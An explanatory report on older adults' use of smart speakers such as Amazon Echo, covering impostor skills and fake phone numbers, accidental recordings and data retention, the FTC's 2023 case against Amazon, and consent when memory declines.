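Alexa normally uses the same voice for all skills, so the voice that read a customer the weather forecast may also take her pizza order. The older New Yorkers Cuadra and colleagues interviewed did not realise that separate companies were involved. On a phone, a customer can see that she has moved from Amazon's app to her bank's.

Younger, well-educated people make the same mistake. In *Alexa, Who Am I Speaking To?* (Major, Huang and colleagues, 2019), 237 university students and online workers answered questions about recorded conversations with Alexa. About 62% thought Amazon had programmed everything Alexa says. Even after the researchers explained third-party skills, only 3% recognised that a skill for setting parental controls was not Amazon's. Nearly nine in ten believed a fake message about a lost Wi-Fi connection.

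Experience did not seem to help. A third of all participants recognised an outside skill that gave baseball scores, compared with 22% of frequent users who had owned a device for at least a year. These frequent users may have grown used to Alexa answering everything smoothly. Using the speaker every day may not teach an older relative to spot an impostor.

Users might notice more easily that they are dealing with another company's skill if it spoke in a different voice. About 80% of participants recognised the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as an outside skill, and Major and colleagues think the voice of its host, Alex Trebek, may have helped them. But people could also have guessed from the famous name, and the researchers had chosen the skill as an easy example. A fairer test would have people use the same unfamiliar skill in Alexa's voice and in another voice.

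Major and colleagues suggest changing the colour of the Echo's light for outside skills, but users already had 12 light patterns to learn, and they can't see the light if the speaker is hidden from view. An Echo Show could display the company's name, but all five participants in Cuadra and colleagues' study had an Echo Show and had not learned from the screen which companies they were dealing with. A spoken announcement, such as "You are now talking to City Pizza", would probably be more helpful to someone with poor eyesight, although hearing it before every order could become annoying.

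### Safeguards against impostors

Researchers do not appear to have tested any of the main safeguards against these frauds with older adults. Major and colleagues' participants were mostly comfortable with technology, and the BBB and AARP published their advice without measuring whether people follow it. We can still judge which safeguards address the right problem.

An assistant could call only verified business numbers, but the protection depends on whether someone has checked that each number belongs to the business. In September 2025, advertisers whose identities Google had verified were promoting fake support lines for the mobile network Three, according to *Scammers are hiding behind Google's ‘click-to-call’ ads* by the British consumer organisation Which?. When Which? called, one of the people who answered asked for an email address and a Three password.

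Business listings are not a complete solution. Scammers have added images containing fake phone numbers to genuine companies' entries on Google Maps, as Williams reported in *Looking For A Business On Google Maps?* (2026). In a stronger system, each bank would supply its own number, and the assistant would refuse to dial any other when a customer asks for that bank. This would work better for large companies than for small businesses such as a local plumber.

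Researchers who audited 90,194 voice apps, or skills, want Amazon to confirm developers' identities, according to NC State (2021). That would make it harder to publish a skill in another company's name. It would not reveal what a genuine developer does with users' answers, so Amazon would also need to keep testing skills after approval.

A ban on spoken requests for passwords is attractive because it is easy to remember. If no legitimate service asks for a password through a speaker, an older person doesn't have to work out which company is talking. People may already partly expect this rule. Nearly nine in ten of Major and colleagues' participants thought that Alexa could not change their Amazon password by voice, although they were often wrong about its other abilities. Amazon could enforce the ban in software by blocking these requests before the speaker plays them.

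But a thief can do a lot with a date of birth and an address, which some legitimate services need. The ban also could not cover what people say on a phone call. Once the speaker has connected an older woman to a fake bank, the criminal can ask her for anything.

Users cannot safely rely on another assistant to check a suspicious number. Willison (2024) describes a man who found a supposed Facebook helpline number and asked Meta's AI assistant whether it was real. The assistant said it was, but the number belonged to a scammer. Meta owns Facebook, so he had good reason to trust the answer.

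Using the number on a bank card, bill or confirmation email is probably the best of these protections because it avoids the search. iDrop News' *FBI Says ‘Take a Beat’* also recommends comparing any number found online with the one on the back of the card. The BBB advises paying by credit card, since disputing a card payment is much easier than recovering money sent by gift card or wire transfer.

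Printed numbers do not always work; the one on Hannon's tickets was disconnected. They are also least convenient for the people who rely most on a voice assistant, such as a man who cannot read the small print on his card or hold the phone while he dials. A relative could copy the number from the card into the man's contacts and check that "call my bank" dials that entry. He could then call by voice without the assistant searching for the number each time.

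## Stored recordings and limits on what is collected and kept

The account linked to an older person's smart speaker already holds some of their personal details and stores more each time they talk to the speaker. A criminal who gets into the account can obtain these details without having to persuade the person to reveal them, as a phone scammer must. The usual remedy is data minimisation, which means collecting only the data a service needs and keeping it no longer than needed. How much this would protect the user depends on what the records contain and who can access them.

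### What builds up

When the mother ordered dishwasher tablets, Amazon received a recording and a transcript of her request, along with the order. After a few years of daily requests, her Alexa history can also show when she gets up, which medicines she asks about and which weeks she was away. *Privacy across the boundary* (2026) lists other information that voice assistants collect, including contact details, payment information, birth data and location. Amazon also infers what its customers might want to buy.

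Amazon keeps recordings and transcripts indefinitely unless the customer deletes them or changes the settings, according to an audit of three assistants in September and October 2025 (De Clark, Bobkova and Shrestha, 2026, *Balancing Usability and Compliance in AI Smart Devices*). Someone who bought an Echo in 2018 and never opened the privacy settings could have eight years of requests stored in their account.

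### How often speakers record by mistake

Some of these recordings contain speech that nobody meant for the assistant. Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, played 134 hours of television programmes to smart speakers in the United States and Britain, and used cameras and network monitoring to see when the speakers started recording. They found no evidence of constant recording. Averaged over all the programmes, the two worst devices, one of them an older Echo Dot set to respond to "Echo", activated by mistake 0.40 times an hour. The highest rate for a single programme was 0.95 an hour, on a Google speaker during the political drama *The West Wing*.

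A newspaper reported in February 2020 that smart speakers could accidentally record people up to 19 times a day. The figure came from a research team's preliminary results, which the team replaced in July after improving its analysis.

Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, tested 11 smart speakers with 13 days of audio from television, news, people reading aloud and recorded dinner parties. They left out activations caused by the wake word itself or a related word, such as "Alexander".

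| Wake word | Accidental activations in all 13 days | In the one day of dinner parties |
|---|---|---|
| "Cortana" (Microsoft) | 198 | 1 |
| "Alexa" | 100 | 1 |
| "Computer" (Amazon) | 80 | 3 |
| "Amazon" | 67 | 10 |
| "Echo" | 43 | 0 |
| "OK Google" or "Hey Google" | 23 | 7 |
| "Hey Siri" | 9 | 1 |

For "Alexa", this is about one accidental activation every three hours, close to the highest averages that Dubois and colleagues found. At that rate, an older person who has the television on for six hours a day would get about two accidental recordings daily. The true number is probably lower in many homes, because the smart speakers in this experiment stood only about a metre from the loudspeaker. The dinner parties better represent a home where people mostly talk to each other, and a whole day of them set off "Alexa" only once.

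Most accidental recordings are short. An Echo sends a second or two of audio before Amazon's cloud software rejects a false wake word. In about half of cases, depending on the wake word, the companies' cloud software also accepted the false wake word, and an Echo could then send ten seconds or more. That is long enough to record someone reading a card number to a shop over the phone, though the device would have to activate just as the person read it out.

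Dubois and colleagues found more mistakes when speech was garbled or in a foreign language. A person whose speech is slurred after a stroke might therefore set off a speaker more often, but neither team tested this. Both experiments are also six years old. For *Not All Speech Is Intent* (2026), human reviewers classified 1,309 of 3,667 interactions with a commercial voice assistant as unintended. The researchers used the collection to test software that catches such mistakes, so it shows that the problem still exists but not how often speakers activate by accident in ordinary homes.

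### Who else has heard the recordings

News emerged in April 2019 that Amazon employees could be listening to customers' conversations with Alexa. Amazon then told US senator Chris Coons that it could keep recordings indefinitely, according to TechRadar's *Amazon Alexa stores voice recordings for as long as it likes*. Schönherr and colleagues recount that reports that summer about staff listening to recordings caused an uproar, and many companies paused their review programmes. Amazon still has people review a small sample of recordings.

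The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces consumer protection law, alleged in its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023) that 30,000 employees had access to the recordings between August 2018 and September 2019, and that about half of them had no business need for it. The figure includes employees who had access whether or not they listened to any recordings, and the FTC did not allege that any employee stole a customer's details.

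Recordings have also reached outsiders. In 2018, a Portland couple's Echo sent one of their conversations, about hardwood floors, to a contact. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Dubois and colleagues (2024), in *Echoes of Privacy*, cite a case from December of that year in which a stranger received 1,700 Alexa recordings. From that many recordings, a stranger could probably piece together someone's routine and perhaps the names of a few relatives, even if no single request revealed much.

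Someone who shares a login can hear the recordings even if Amazon makes no mistake, and can filter them by date, device or profile, according to Amazon's *Review Your Alexa Voice History*. For example, a nephew who has his aunt's password so that he can order groceries could select her bedroom speaker and listen to what she asked last Tuesday. Amazon's instructions don't show how often relatives do this.

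### What advertisers can learn

Amazon also uses some of these records to choose advertisements. Iqbal, Nikkhah Bahrami and colleagues (2022), in *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem*, set up nine Echo speakers on separate accounts. On each one, they installed and used 50 popular skills on a different subject, such as fashion, health or religion. They used no skills on a tenth account. The researchers then requested the data Amazon held on each account, and visited websites while signed in to see how much advertisers would bid to reach that user.

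Amazon had inferred shopping interests for three of the nine accounts. For example, it labeled the fashion account with fashion, beauty products and video entertainment. The researchers concluded that Amazon was at least using records of which skills someone had used, and noted that it did not use the voice recordings directly to infer interests.

Advertisers bid significantly more for six of the nine accounts than for the unused one. The highest bids for the health account were up to 30 times higher than the average for the unused account, but the health account's bids as a whole were not significantly higher.

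Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues compared Alexa, Google's assistant and Siri in 1,171 experiments over 20 months. They created new accounts, asked questions typical of a certain kind of customer and then checked which labels the companies had assigned to each account. General questions to Alexa produced no labels. Commands such as adding a product to a shopping list produced the expected label every time, after about eight days on average. Someone who adds dog food to an Alexa shopping list will therefore probably be labelled a "pet supplies" customer.

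Google's labels described users' personal traits more than their shopping interests, and many were wrong. Before anyone used the 200 new accounts, Google had labeled 195 as belonging to homeowners and 194 as belonging to people with moderately high incomes. Google corrected some labels after the accounts were used to ask spoken questions, including the labels on eight in ten accounts that posed as renters, but it never corrected those for income or parenthood. The researchers found no labels based on requests to Siri.

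Opting out of profiling worked at both Amazon and Google. Google also let users correct individual labels, whereas Amazon customers could remove inferred labels only by opting out altogether. But opting out of advertising does not delete the recordings and orders stored in the account.

### What an identity thief would still need

A thief would normally need a retired American's full name, address, date of birth and Social Security number to open a credit card in his name. A recording of him asking about the weather contains none of these, and Amazon's inference that he likes gardening wouldn't help either. The thief would first have to get the records, then look for something useful among years of requests for timers and radio stations, and still find the missing details elsewhere.

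A thief with the Amazon password could spend money on the stored card without playing any recordings. But the recordings would give the thief information that appears nowhere else in the account, such as a doctor's name or the date of an operation. Such details would make a fraudulent call more convincing, and the thief could also use the audio to clone the speaker's voice.

The stored information could become more useful to thieves as assistants remember more. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) showed that Google's Gemini could disclose remembered details, such as a home address or a mother's maiden name, when it sent emails for a user.

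None of the exposures described above was a documented case of identity theft. The FTC alleged that Amazon had harmed its customers' privacy but did not allege that anyone had lost money. On this evidence, keeping fewer recordings mainly protects against prying relatives, excessive staff access and accidental disclosure. Someone more worried about theft would probably benefit more from a password that nobody else knows.

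### Stopping audio before it leaves the home

Turning off the microphone is the most complete measure, because the speaker then has nothing to record. The account still keeps everything already in it, along with new orders and requests typed into the app. The speaker also can't respond until someone turns the microphone back on, so a woman who has fallen in the hallway could not use it to call her daughter. Turning the microphone off for a few minutes makes more sense, for instance while the user reads a card number to a shop over the phone.

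*Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023) describes jamming devices that researchers have built to sit on top of a speaker and feed interference into its microphone. For most older people, this would be an extra gadget that does roughly the same job as the mute button.

Filtering is less drastic because it tries to block only accidental audio. The Echo's wake-word check is one such filter. Schönherr and colleagues reverse-engineered the software of an early Echo and found that it did not upload sounds it had classed as near misses. The device also stored 50 acoustic "fingerprints", mostly of current Amazon advertisements, so that an "Alexa" in a commercial would not start a recording. But it regularly sent Amazon a list of the fingerprints it had detected, and the researchers warned that Amazon could use these to work out what a household watches.

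Since April 2020, Google has let people adjust how readily its speakers respond to the wake word. A less sensitive speaker should make fewer accidental recordings, but it may also fail to respond to someone with a quiet voice.

The software tested in *Not All Speech Is Intent* acts after speech recognition has transcribed the sound. If it classifies the speech as not addressed to the assistant, it blocks the request, which could prevent an accidental order. On a speaker like the Echo, though, speech recognition happens in the cloud, so the company would already have the audio.

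Processing requests on the device avoids this problem because the audio can stay in the home. *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Personalized Smart Homes via Tailored Small Language Models* (2025) argues for running small language models locally, partly because using a cloud model may reveal which appliances are on and what people do at home each day. Some data would still have to leave the home, such as the pickup address for a taxi or the address and payment details for a shop order.

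### The Echo change of March 2025

Until 2025, some Echo owners in the United States could choose local processing through a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings". According to Gizmodo, it was available only on the latest Echo Dot, the Echo Show 10 and the Echo Show 15. The blog post *Alexa Removing “Do Not Send Voice Recordings” Feature* explains that audio from calls and messages and Voice ID samples still went to the cloud when the setting was on.

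On 14 March 2025, Amazon emailed customers that it would end the option two weeks later. Popular Science's *Alexa is about to send everything you tell it to Amazon* reported that the email apparently went only to people who had the setting switched on. Probably few people did, since SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out* describes the setting as little used.

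Amazon attributed the change to new generative AI features that relied on the processing power of its cloud. This is plausible for the large language models behind Alexa+, which need far more computing power than a small speaker has. It is a less convincing reason to stop processing simple requests locally, since these devices had already been setting timers that way.

If customers did nothing, Amazon switched them on 28 March to "Don't save recordings" instead of its usual default of indefinite storage. Their audio would go to the cloud, and Amazon would delete it after processing the request. Amazon also deleted any recordings it had saved earlier. But customers who save no recordings cannot use Voice ID. The Conversation (2025) criticised Amazon for making people give up personalised features to stop it keeping their recordings.

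Nothing changed for most older people with an Echo, because their requests had always gone to the cloud. The few who had used the setting no longer have a technical barrier and must rely on a promise that their recordings will be deleted.

### Saving less or recognising voices

Any Echo owner can choose "Don't save recordings". The setting also deletes the account's existing recordings and Voice ID, and it can take up to 36 hours to take effect, according to Amazon's *Delete Alexa Voice Recordings Automatically*.

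Amazon still keeps the transcripts, along with anything the customer has typed, for 30 days after the last interaction in a chat, and each return to that chat restarts the 30 days. For spoken requests in the Amazon shopping app, Amazon deletes the audio automatically but keeps the transcript until the customer deletes it. Amazon also keeps the order history.

Families who want only certain people, such as an older woman and her daughter, to be able to buy things through an Amazon speaker need Voice ID, which works only if they let Amazon save recordings. If they want Amazon to save none, they can require a voice code for purchases, which a carer may overhear, or turn off voice purchasing.

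This conflict results partly from how Amazon designed its settings. In principle, a company could keep the numbers that describe a customer's voice and delete her everyday requests, though those numbers would still be sensitive.

As a possible compromise, customers can have Amazon automatically delete recordings, transcripts and typed requests after three or 18 months. The account then contains only those from the most recent period, plus the orders. However, Amazon warns that Voice ID may stop working after the recordings it is based on are deleted, so a family that uses this setting should occasionally check that Alexa still recognises everyone.

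Deleting audio also removes the best evidence of who placed a disputed order. A transcript shows only what the person said, and under the strictest setting it may be deleted before the card statement arrives. For a household with several visitors, keeping three months of recordings is probably more useful than keeping none. Someone who lives alone and has turned off voice purchasing has much less reason to keep them.

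Customers can also delete individual recordings in the app. On the older Alexa they could do this by voice as well, but Amazon's *Ask Alexa to Delete Your Voice History* notes that this does not work with Alexa+. A carer can therefore no longer wipe the evidence of an unauthorised order by asking Alexa to delete it. But someone who can't use the app may need help from the same relative she doesn't want listening to her questions.

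### The FTC's case over failed deletion

All these settings rely on the company deleting what it has agreed to delete. In May 2023 the US Justice Department sued Amazon on the FTC's behalf, alleging that the company had repeatedly failed to do so. Several of the allegations covered Alexa users of every age, although news coverage and the government's announcements concentrated on children.

The FTC alleged that until mid-2019, when customers asked Amazon to delete a recording, it deleted the audio but kept the written transcript elsewhere and used it to improve its products. The transcript and the "play" button both disappeared from the customer's screen, so the text seemed to have been deleted along with the audio. An older man who had deleted a question about memory loss, for example, could not have known that Amazon still had the transcript.

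The FTC made similar allegations about location data from the Alexa phone app. Amazon discovered in February 2018 that it was keeping locations that customers had asked it to delete. That October it wrongly treated the problem as solved, and it kept finding more errors for years. According to the FTC, it did not get the problem fully under control until early 2022.

The FTC alleged that Amazon broke US law by storing young children's Alexa recordings indefinitely. The law allows companies to keep young children's data only for as long as reasonably necessary. More than 800,000 children under 13 had their own Alexa profiles. Amazon said it needed the recordings to respond to children, let parents review them and improve speech recognition. The FTC answered that Amazon needed a recording for only a few seconds to respond to a request.

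The same argument seems to apply to a request from an 80-year-old. The FTC noted that Amazon also kept adults' recordings indefinitely by default, but it did not charge this as a violation in itself. For adults, the charges were mainly that Amazon failed to delete data when people asked it to.

Amazon agreed to a $25 million civil penalty without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023). The Justice Department's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty* confirms that a federal court then entered the order. Amazon must delete voice and location data when customers ask, explain why it keeps voice data and how to delete it, and not mislead anyone about either. Amazon responded publicly that customers could already view, hear and delete their recordings or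 choose not to have them saved.

The order leaves some gaps for older users. Amazon may not use deleted recordings to create or improve products, but it may keep any product it made with them before the deletion. Speech-recognition software trained on a woman's requests can therefore remain in use after she deletes them. The order requires a 20-year privacy programme, but only for location data. Amazon must delete the data in a child's profile that has gone unused for 18 months, unless a parent objects, but the order has no equivalent rule for adults. If a man stops using his Echo when he moves into a nursing home, his recordings can stay in his account for as long as it is on the default setting.

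The case also makes the end of local processing more significant than one would expect from its small number of users. An Echo Dot owner who used to keep her requests at home now depends on Amazon to delete them properly.

### Google, Apple and the importance of defaults

Like Amazon, Google stores both audio and transcripts from its home speakers in the cloud and uses the resulting profiles for personalisation and advertising, according to De Clark and colleagues. Schönherr and colleagues found in 2020 that Google offered the same choice of automatic deletion after three or 18 months. Siri does more of its processing on the device. Apple links the transcripts it stores in the cloud to an identifier that changes regularly, and later removes that link.

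De Clark and colleagues scored the assistants against the ten principles of Canada's privacy law. Siri got 18 out of 20, Google Home 16 and Alexa 15. Siri did best partly because Apple did not sign people up for optional services automatically. The researchers describe the scores as indicative, not as a legal judgement. They tested a first-generation Google speaker and Siri on a laptop in 2025, before Apple released Siri AI, so the results may not apply to the newest assistants.

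Greater privacy can make it harder for users to check which recordings a company has. Dubois and colleagues found in 2020 that Amazon and Google showed customers all the recordings their speakers had made, including accidental ones, while Apple did not let HomePod owners view theirs. A daughter trying to find out who ordered something, or a woman wondering what her speaker recorded during dinner, could have checked the recordings with an Amazon Echo.

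De Clark and colleagues also had three people aged 18 to 24 try the privacy settings. On average, they needed 95 seconds to turn off the saving of voice history on Google Home, 103 seconds on Alexa and 140 seconds on Siri. Apple put the setting outside Siri's own menu. Google put it in the user's Google account, but displayed a message confirming each change. The testers were confused to learn that their choice on Alexa might take 36 hours to take effect.

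Three testers are too few for a reliable ranking, but if young adults get lost in these menus, many older people probably will too. Most of the older Echo users Lachs and colleagues interviewed had never explored these menus. A shorter default retention period would protect them without requiring them to do anything. Amazon already deletes recordings after processing them in the version of Alexa it offers to retirement communities, so it could evidently run the assistant in private homes without keeping years of audio. Customers who want Voice ID, or a record of who ordered what, could then choose to save more.

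## Consent, declining memory and help from relatives

A person validly consents to a company saving her recordings or sharing her address only if she knows and understands what will happen, is free to refuse and can later change her mind. In *More than just informed*, a survey of 360 people about smart homes, Chiang, Khan and colleagues (2024) use a longer list of criteria: whether consent is freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic, specific and unburdensome.

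The mother whose daughter set up her Echo has given very little consent by either standard. Her daughter accepted Amazon's terms, so nobody had to explain them to the mother. She may not know that her pizza order goes to another company. She can refuse to speak to the Echo, but it will still listen for its wake word while she talks to her friends. She would need the app on her daughter's phone to delete her recordings or cancel a skill's access to her details.

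In her Canadian dissertation, *Aging in Place with Google and Amazon Smart Speakers* (2023), Percy Campbell argues that meaningful consent can be difficult to obtain from any smart speaker user, especially from older people with little experience of technology. She also examines how companies market the speakers to carers as well as to older people, promising medication reminders, emergency contacts and companionship. A relative may therefore be persuaded by the advertising and agree to the terms for a device with a microphone that the older person will live with.

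### Gifts, care homes and visitors

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the privacy researcher Alisa Frik wrote in Generations that many older people had no part in choosing their devices. Relatives gave them the devices, and some recipients were too polite to refuse. Others accepted cameras or fall detectors to spare their families worry, or because relatives persuaded them that they needed the equipment to keep living at home. People have little freedom to refuse a device if they expect that refusing will restart an argument about moving into a care home.

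Residents of care homes and people with chronic illnesses were more often resigned to losing privacy in exchange for care and safety. A consent form signed with the admission papers might satisfy Amazon's rule that property managers obtain residents' consent, but a resident who depends on the staff for meals and washing may not want to seem difficult by refusing. She would have a freer choice if she could refuse the speaker and still have an ordinary call button.

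People who accept monitoring do not necessarily want every carer to see everything. According to Frik, their preferences depend on who receives the information, why that person needs it, how urgent it is and how they might react. A woman might want her daughter to know that she has fallen, but not that she has been asking Alexa about depression.

Visitors have usually not agreed to anything. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (2025) examined the English-language privacy policies of major brands. It reports that the policies typically mention bystanders, if at all, in obscure disclaimers meant to make the device's owner responsible for them. The policies give owners almost no practical help with this responsibility. An 80-year-old who invites friends to play cards may therefore have taken on a duty that nobody explained to her.

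*Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps* (2026) found similar neglect and recommends telling owners about bystanders when they create an account. It also proposes a setting that pauses data collection during visits, and a way for guests to request deletion of their data. The mute button already lets a host pause a smart speaker, but she has to remember to press it. Deletion on request would help fewer people, since a guest must first realise that the speaker recorded her.

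The problem is greater for assistants that store what they hear to help people with poor memories. *REMORA* (2026) describes one such assistant, whose records would include the words of the user's friends and relatives. Its designers therefore included a visible sign of recording, records that people can review, and reliable deletion in the basic design instead of making them optional settings.

### Saying yes aloud

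In 2021 Amazon introduced "voice-forward consent", which lets a customer give a skill access to personal data during a conversation instead of in the Alexa app. In Amazon's example, a customer asks a taxi skill for a ride. The skill says it needs her name, location and mobile number, and Alexa asks whether she approves.

Giving permission by voice is much easier for someone who can't read a phone screen. But Seymour, Coté and Such (2022), in *Can you meaningfully consent in eight seconds?*, found that the process fell short of informed consent. Alexa waits eight seconds for an answer before asking again, which pressures the customer. She has already told the skill where she wants to go, so refusing will probably waste that effort. The request lasts about 20 seconds but doesn't name the skill's developer. At the time, customers also couldn't withdraw permission by voice.

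Because Alexa and the skill normally sound the same, a dishonest developer could also imitate Amazon's request. Anyone in the room can answer the request, so a visitor could approve sharing the account holder's phone number. Seymour and colleagues based their criticisms on earlier research, European law and Amazon's documentation, not on observing customers. Amazon may have changed the process for Alexa+.

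In a second study, reported in *Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice*, Seymour, Coté and Such (2023) asked eight experts from universities, industry and the public sector to rate 41 possible rules for spoken consent. The experts judged whether each rule was relevant, whether companies could carry it out and whether users could cope with it. They then read one another's anonymous comments on the most disputed rules and could change their ratings.

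The experts strongly supported seven rules. The request for consent should sound clearly different from the skill, for example by using another voice, and should require a clear yes. It should explain how to withdraw consent and whether the skill will track the user. Users should be able to cancel a skill's access by voice. Companies such as Amazon should require these skills to publish a privacy policy and regularly check that the link to it works.

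The experts disagreed about how much else a voice assistant should say aloud. Why a company collects data and how long it keeps it are both relevant, but few people would sit through a spoken privacy policy. One expert feared that companies would use metaphors to hide the truth, while others thought metaphors could help people who find privacy confusing.

Several experts also objected to asking for consent when the company would collect the data anyway. A taxi company can't send a car without a pickup address, so asking "Do you approve?" suggests a choice the customer doesn't really have. Seymour and colleagues recommend that the skill instead tell customers which data it needs and how to stop. Alexa could then ask for approval only for optional sharing, such as using their address for advertising, and customers would have fewer questions to answer.

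### How people respond to spoken requests

Amazon's permission system covers only details stored in the customer's account. A skill can ask her aloud for her date of birth, and she can answer without being asked for permission. Sabir, S.B. and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy by Voice*, interviewed 21 Alexa users. About half had not realised that skills come from other companies. Most wanted a warning before they gave out information, although some worried that frequent warnings would be a nuisance or that people would learn to ignore them.

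The researchers then made videos of a skill that keeps a to-do list. One version asked for a phone number, which it needed to text reminders, and the other asked for a home address, which it did not need. The researchers added 20 warnings that the information would go to an outside developer, and 160 people each rated five of the warnings.

People preferred to hear the warning before the skill asked for the information, and in Alexa's usual voice. When the skill asked for a phone number, they gave the highest average rating (4.03 out of 5) to a spoken warning that did not require an answer. When it asked for an address it did not need, they gave the highest average rating (3.93) to a warning that stopped the conversation until the user gave permission. Also sending a notification to the user's phone made no significant difference to the ratings.

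The preference for Alexa's usual voice conflicts with the experts' advice to make the request sound different. But Sabir and colleagues measured which warnings people liked, not whether they understood who was asking. A second voice might irritate listeners but still help them notice that another company is involved. The researchers also recruited nobody over 65 for the video study, so older people may have different preferences. The videos with warnings lasted 54 seconds on average, compared with 38 seconds without a warning, and someone with a poor memory might lose track of her original request in that time.

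Hearing a permission request instead of reading it does not seem to make people careless. In *Exploring the Impact of Modality and Speech Rate Manipulation*, Leschanowsky, Sergeeva and colleagues (2025) had 343 British adults, with an average age of 42, either read or listen to a request from an imaginary app. In the mildest requests, the app promised to delete the data after the conversation. In the most intrusive, it asked for details such as credit card information or medical history and would keep them for ten years.

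People were significantly less willing to accept a spoken request than a written one at the middle of the three levels, where the company would keep the data for six months and share it with other European companies. The difference was not significant at the other two levels. Some listeners said they would have preferred written text or a link to more information. Some people in both groups misunderstood the request. Even after one that promised immediate deletion, some wanted to know how long the company would keep their data, although they could reread or replay the request as often as they liked.

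In a second experiment with 594 people, Leschanowsky and colleagues found that changing how an artificial voice delivered the choices, but not the words, could make people more likely to accept. A company might do this on purpose or by accident. If Amazon used one tested recording for every consent request, individual developers would have less chance to influence the answer.

### Asking once, asking again or setting safer defaults

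An assistant can ask for permission once during setup, ask each time a service requests data, or start with protective settings that the user can relax. Asking once interrupts people least, but the person who answers may be the user's daughter or a care home manager. The assistant may also change a great deal afterwards, adding functions such as holiday booking that someone who accepted an Echo for music in 2018 did not have in mind.

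A consent question asked at the moment of use is easier to understand because it concerns something the person is trying to do, but they may be in a hurry to finish. Smartphone research cited by Seymour and colleagues suggests that people grant apps more permissions when asked in the middle of a task, especially if the request is poorly explained. Repeated questions can also tire people until they agree without thinking.

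Several members of the expert panel liked letting users set general rules in advance, such as "never let skills track me". But consent under European law has to be for a specific purpose, so a general yes to future requests may not be valid. Seymour and colleagues suggest basing default settings on what most people consider appropriate. For example, the assistant might give a taxi service a customer's location but not her email address. They recognise that Amazon and Google would have a conflict of interest in choosing these defaults, and suggest that consumer groups or non-profit organisations could run such a system.

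For many older users, protective defaults are probably the best starting point. They protect people who never open the settings and spare everyone else a long series of decisions. The assistant could ask only about unusual events, such as the first payment to a new company. The main drawback is that useful features may stay off until somebody turns them on, which is a real loss for anyone who depends on medication reminders and doesn't know how to enable them.

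### Renewing consent when memory declines

A person with mild cognitive impairment may understand what they are agreeing to and forget it a month later. In their first paper, Seymour and colleagues suggested that assistants could check in with users in the weeks and months after they consented. The expert panel in the second study was unenthusiastic. One member said that asking once should be enough, and another expected people to stop paying attention.

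That objection is sensible for most users, but someone who has forgotten that her speaker saves recordings can't decide to stop it. A relative could raise the subject during an ordinary visit, show her the mute button and ask whether she still wants the speaker in the bedroom. This would probably work better than having Alexa interrupt her to ask about data sharing.

Ideally, people would decide what they want before their memory gets worse. But in *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent* (2025), healthy older adults resisted adopting an AI agent for their care before the first signs of decline. *Navigating Privacy and Trust* (Larubbio, Grba and Freed, 2025) describes a study in which older people looked at storyboards of an assistant sharing their information. The participants wanted the assistant to preserve their control for as long as possible and tell carers more only if their health declined.

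Someone would have to decide when that point had arrived. Software might try, since the survey by Spangler and colleagues was part of a project to detect cognitive decline from voice commands. The assistant would then be making something close to a medical judgement about its owner and reporting it to her family. It seems safer for her to choose in advance who will decide, whom they should consult and what the assistant may share afterwards.

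Any such arrangement should also be easy to reverse. *The Illusion of Choice in Discussing Cybersecurity Safeguards* (Mentis, Madjaroff and colleagues, 2020) cites a Minnesota study in which 40% of people with mild cognitive impairment returned to normal ability. Over the next six years, 60% of those who recovered developed dementia. A family that takes over a relative's account after a diagnosis may need to give it back, and later discuss the arrangement again.

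### How couples make these decisions

Mentis and colleagues interviewed ten married couples in Maryland about online safety in general. One partner in each couple had mild cognitive impairment, diagnosed between three months and two years earlier. The couples wanted to make decisions together, but most of the carers ended up acting alone. The researchers attribute this mainly to a lack of suitable options between changing nothing and removing internet access altogether.

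Mentis, Madjaroff and Massey, in *Upside and Downside Risk in Online Security for Older Adults*, had earlier found carers improvising between these extremes. Some watched while their partner was online or took over email. Others allowed only certain services, or let their partner book a trip and checked it afterwards. Every couple had recently had at least one minor security incident, and most carers were reacting to problems as they arose. These approaches take up a lot of the carer's time, and a carer can't supervise the use of a smart speaker all day.

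Voice assistants already have a few settings that a couple could discuss, such as a voice code for purchases or automatic deletion of recordings after three months. A spending limit would be another option. For instance, the partner with declining memory could still order groceries alone, while holiday bookings would need both partners' approval.

Researchers have since given couples with memory concerns a prototype with a wider choice of safety settings. *Citizens Too* reports on informal interviews and a diary study with couples using one. Khoo, McDonald and Mentis (2025), in *Negotiating Choice in Online Safeguards for Older Couples with Memory Concerns*, observed that partners worked together closely but did not take equal turns in discussion. How they made decisions often reflected habits formed long before the memory problems. Khoo and colleagues therefore argue that safety tools should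 help couples explore and negotiate, without insisting on equal discussion and explicit agreement.

This would suit a couple in which one partner has always handled the computer and the other is glad of it. It is less reassuring if one partner has always controlled the money, because an outsider may not be able to tell the two couples apart. Getting a clear yes from each partner on decisions about spending and recordings still seems worth the awkwardness.

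Little other research is available. Talbot, Lovett and colleagues (2026) screened 2,014 articles for *Online safety challenges in dementia and mild cognitive impairment* and found only 13 suitable studies. Carers did most of the protective work, usually by monitoring the person or responding after something had gone wrong. The researchers also reviewed 14 public guides, which offered little help with deciding whether to share a password.

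### Supported decisions and powers of attorney

With supported decision-making, a relative explains the options and the older person still chooses. A son might say, "The speaker keeps what you ask it. Do you want it to keep that for three months, or not at all?" His mother may be able to answer this even if she can't follow Amazon's terms of use. If she can't manage investments, she may still be able to decide who is allowed to listen to her.

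A power of attorney is a legal document in which someone authorises another person to act for her. She must make it while she still understands what it means. Seymour and colleagues note that European data protection law does not forbid one person to consent for another, if that person has the authority and the consent is otherwise valid. But authority to pay a mother's bills does not obviously include permission to play back her conversations with Alexa. A family drawing up the document could ask the lawyer to cover online accounts and recordings separately.

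### Shared passwords and safer ways to help

Most help with money is much less formal. In Britain, almost 20% of adults help someone with basic money tasks, according to LINK's *Hidden Heroes*. They most often reported helping parents (30%), followed by partners (26%), while only 4% had helped someone they were paid to care for.

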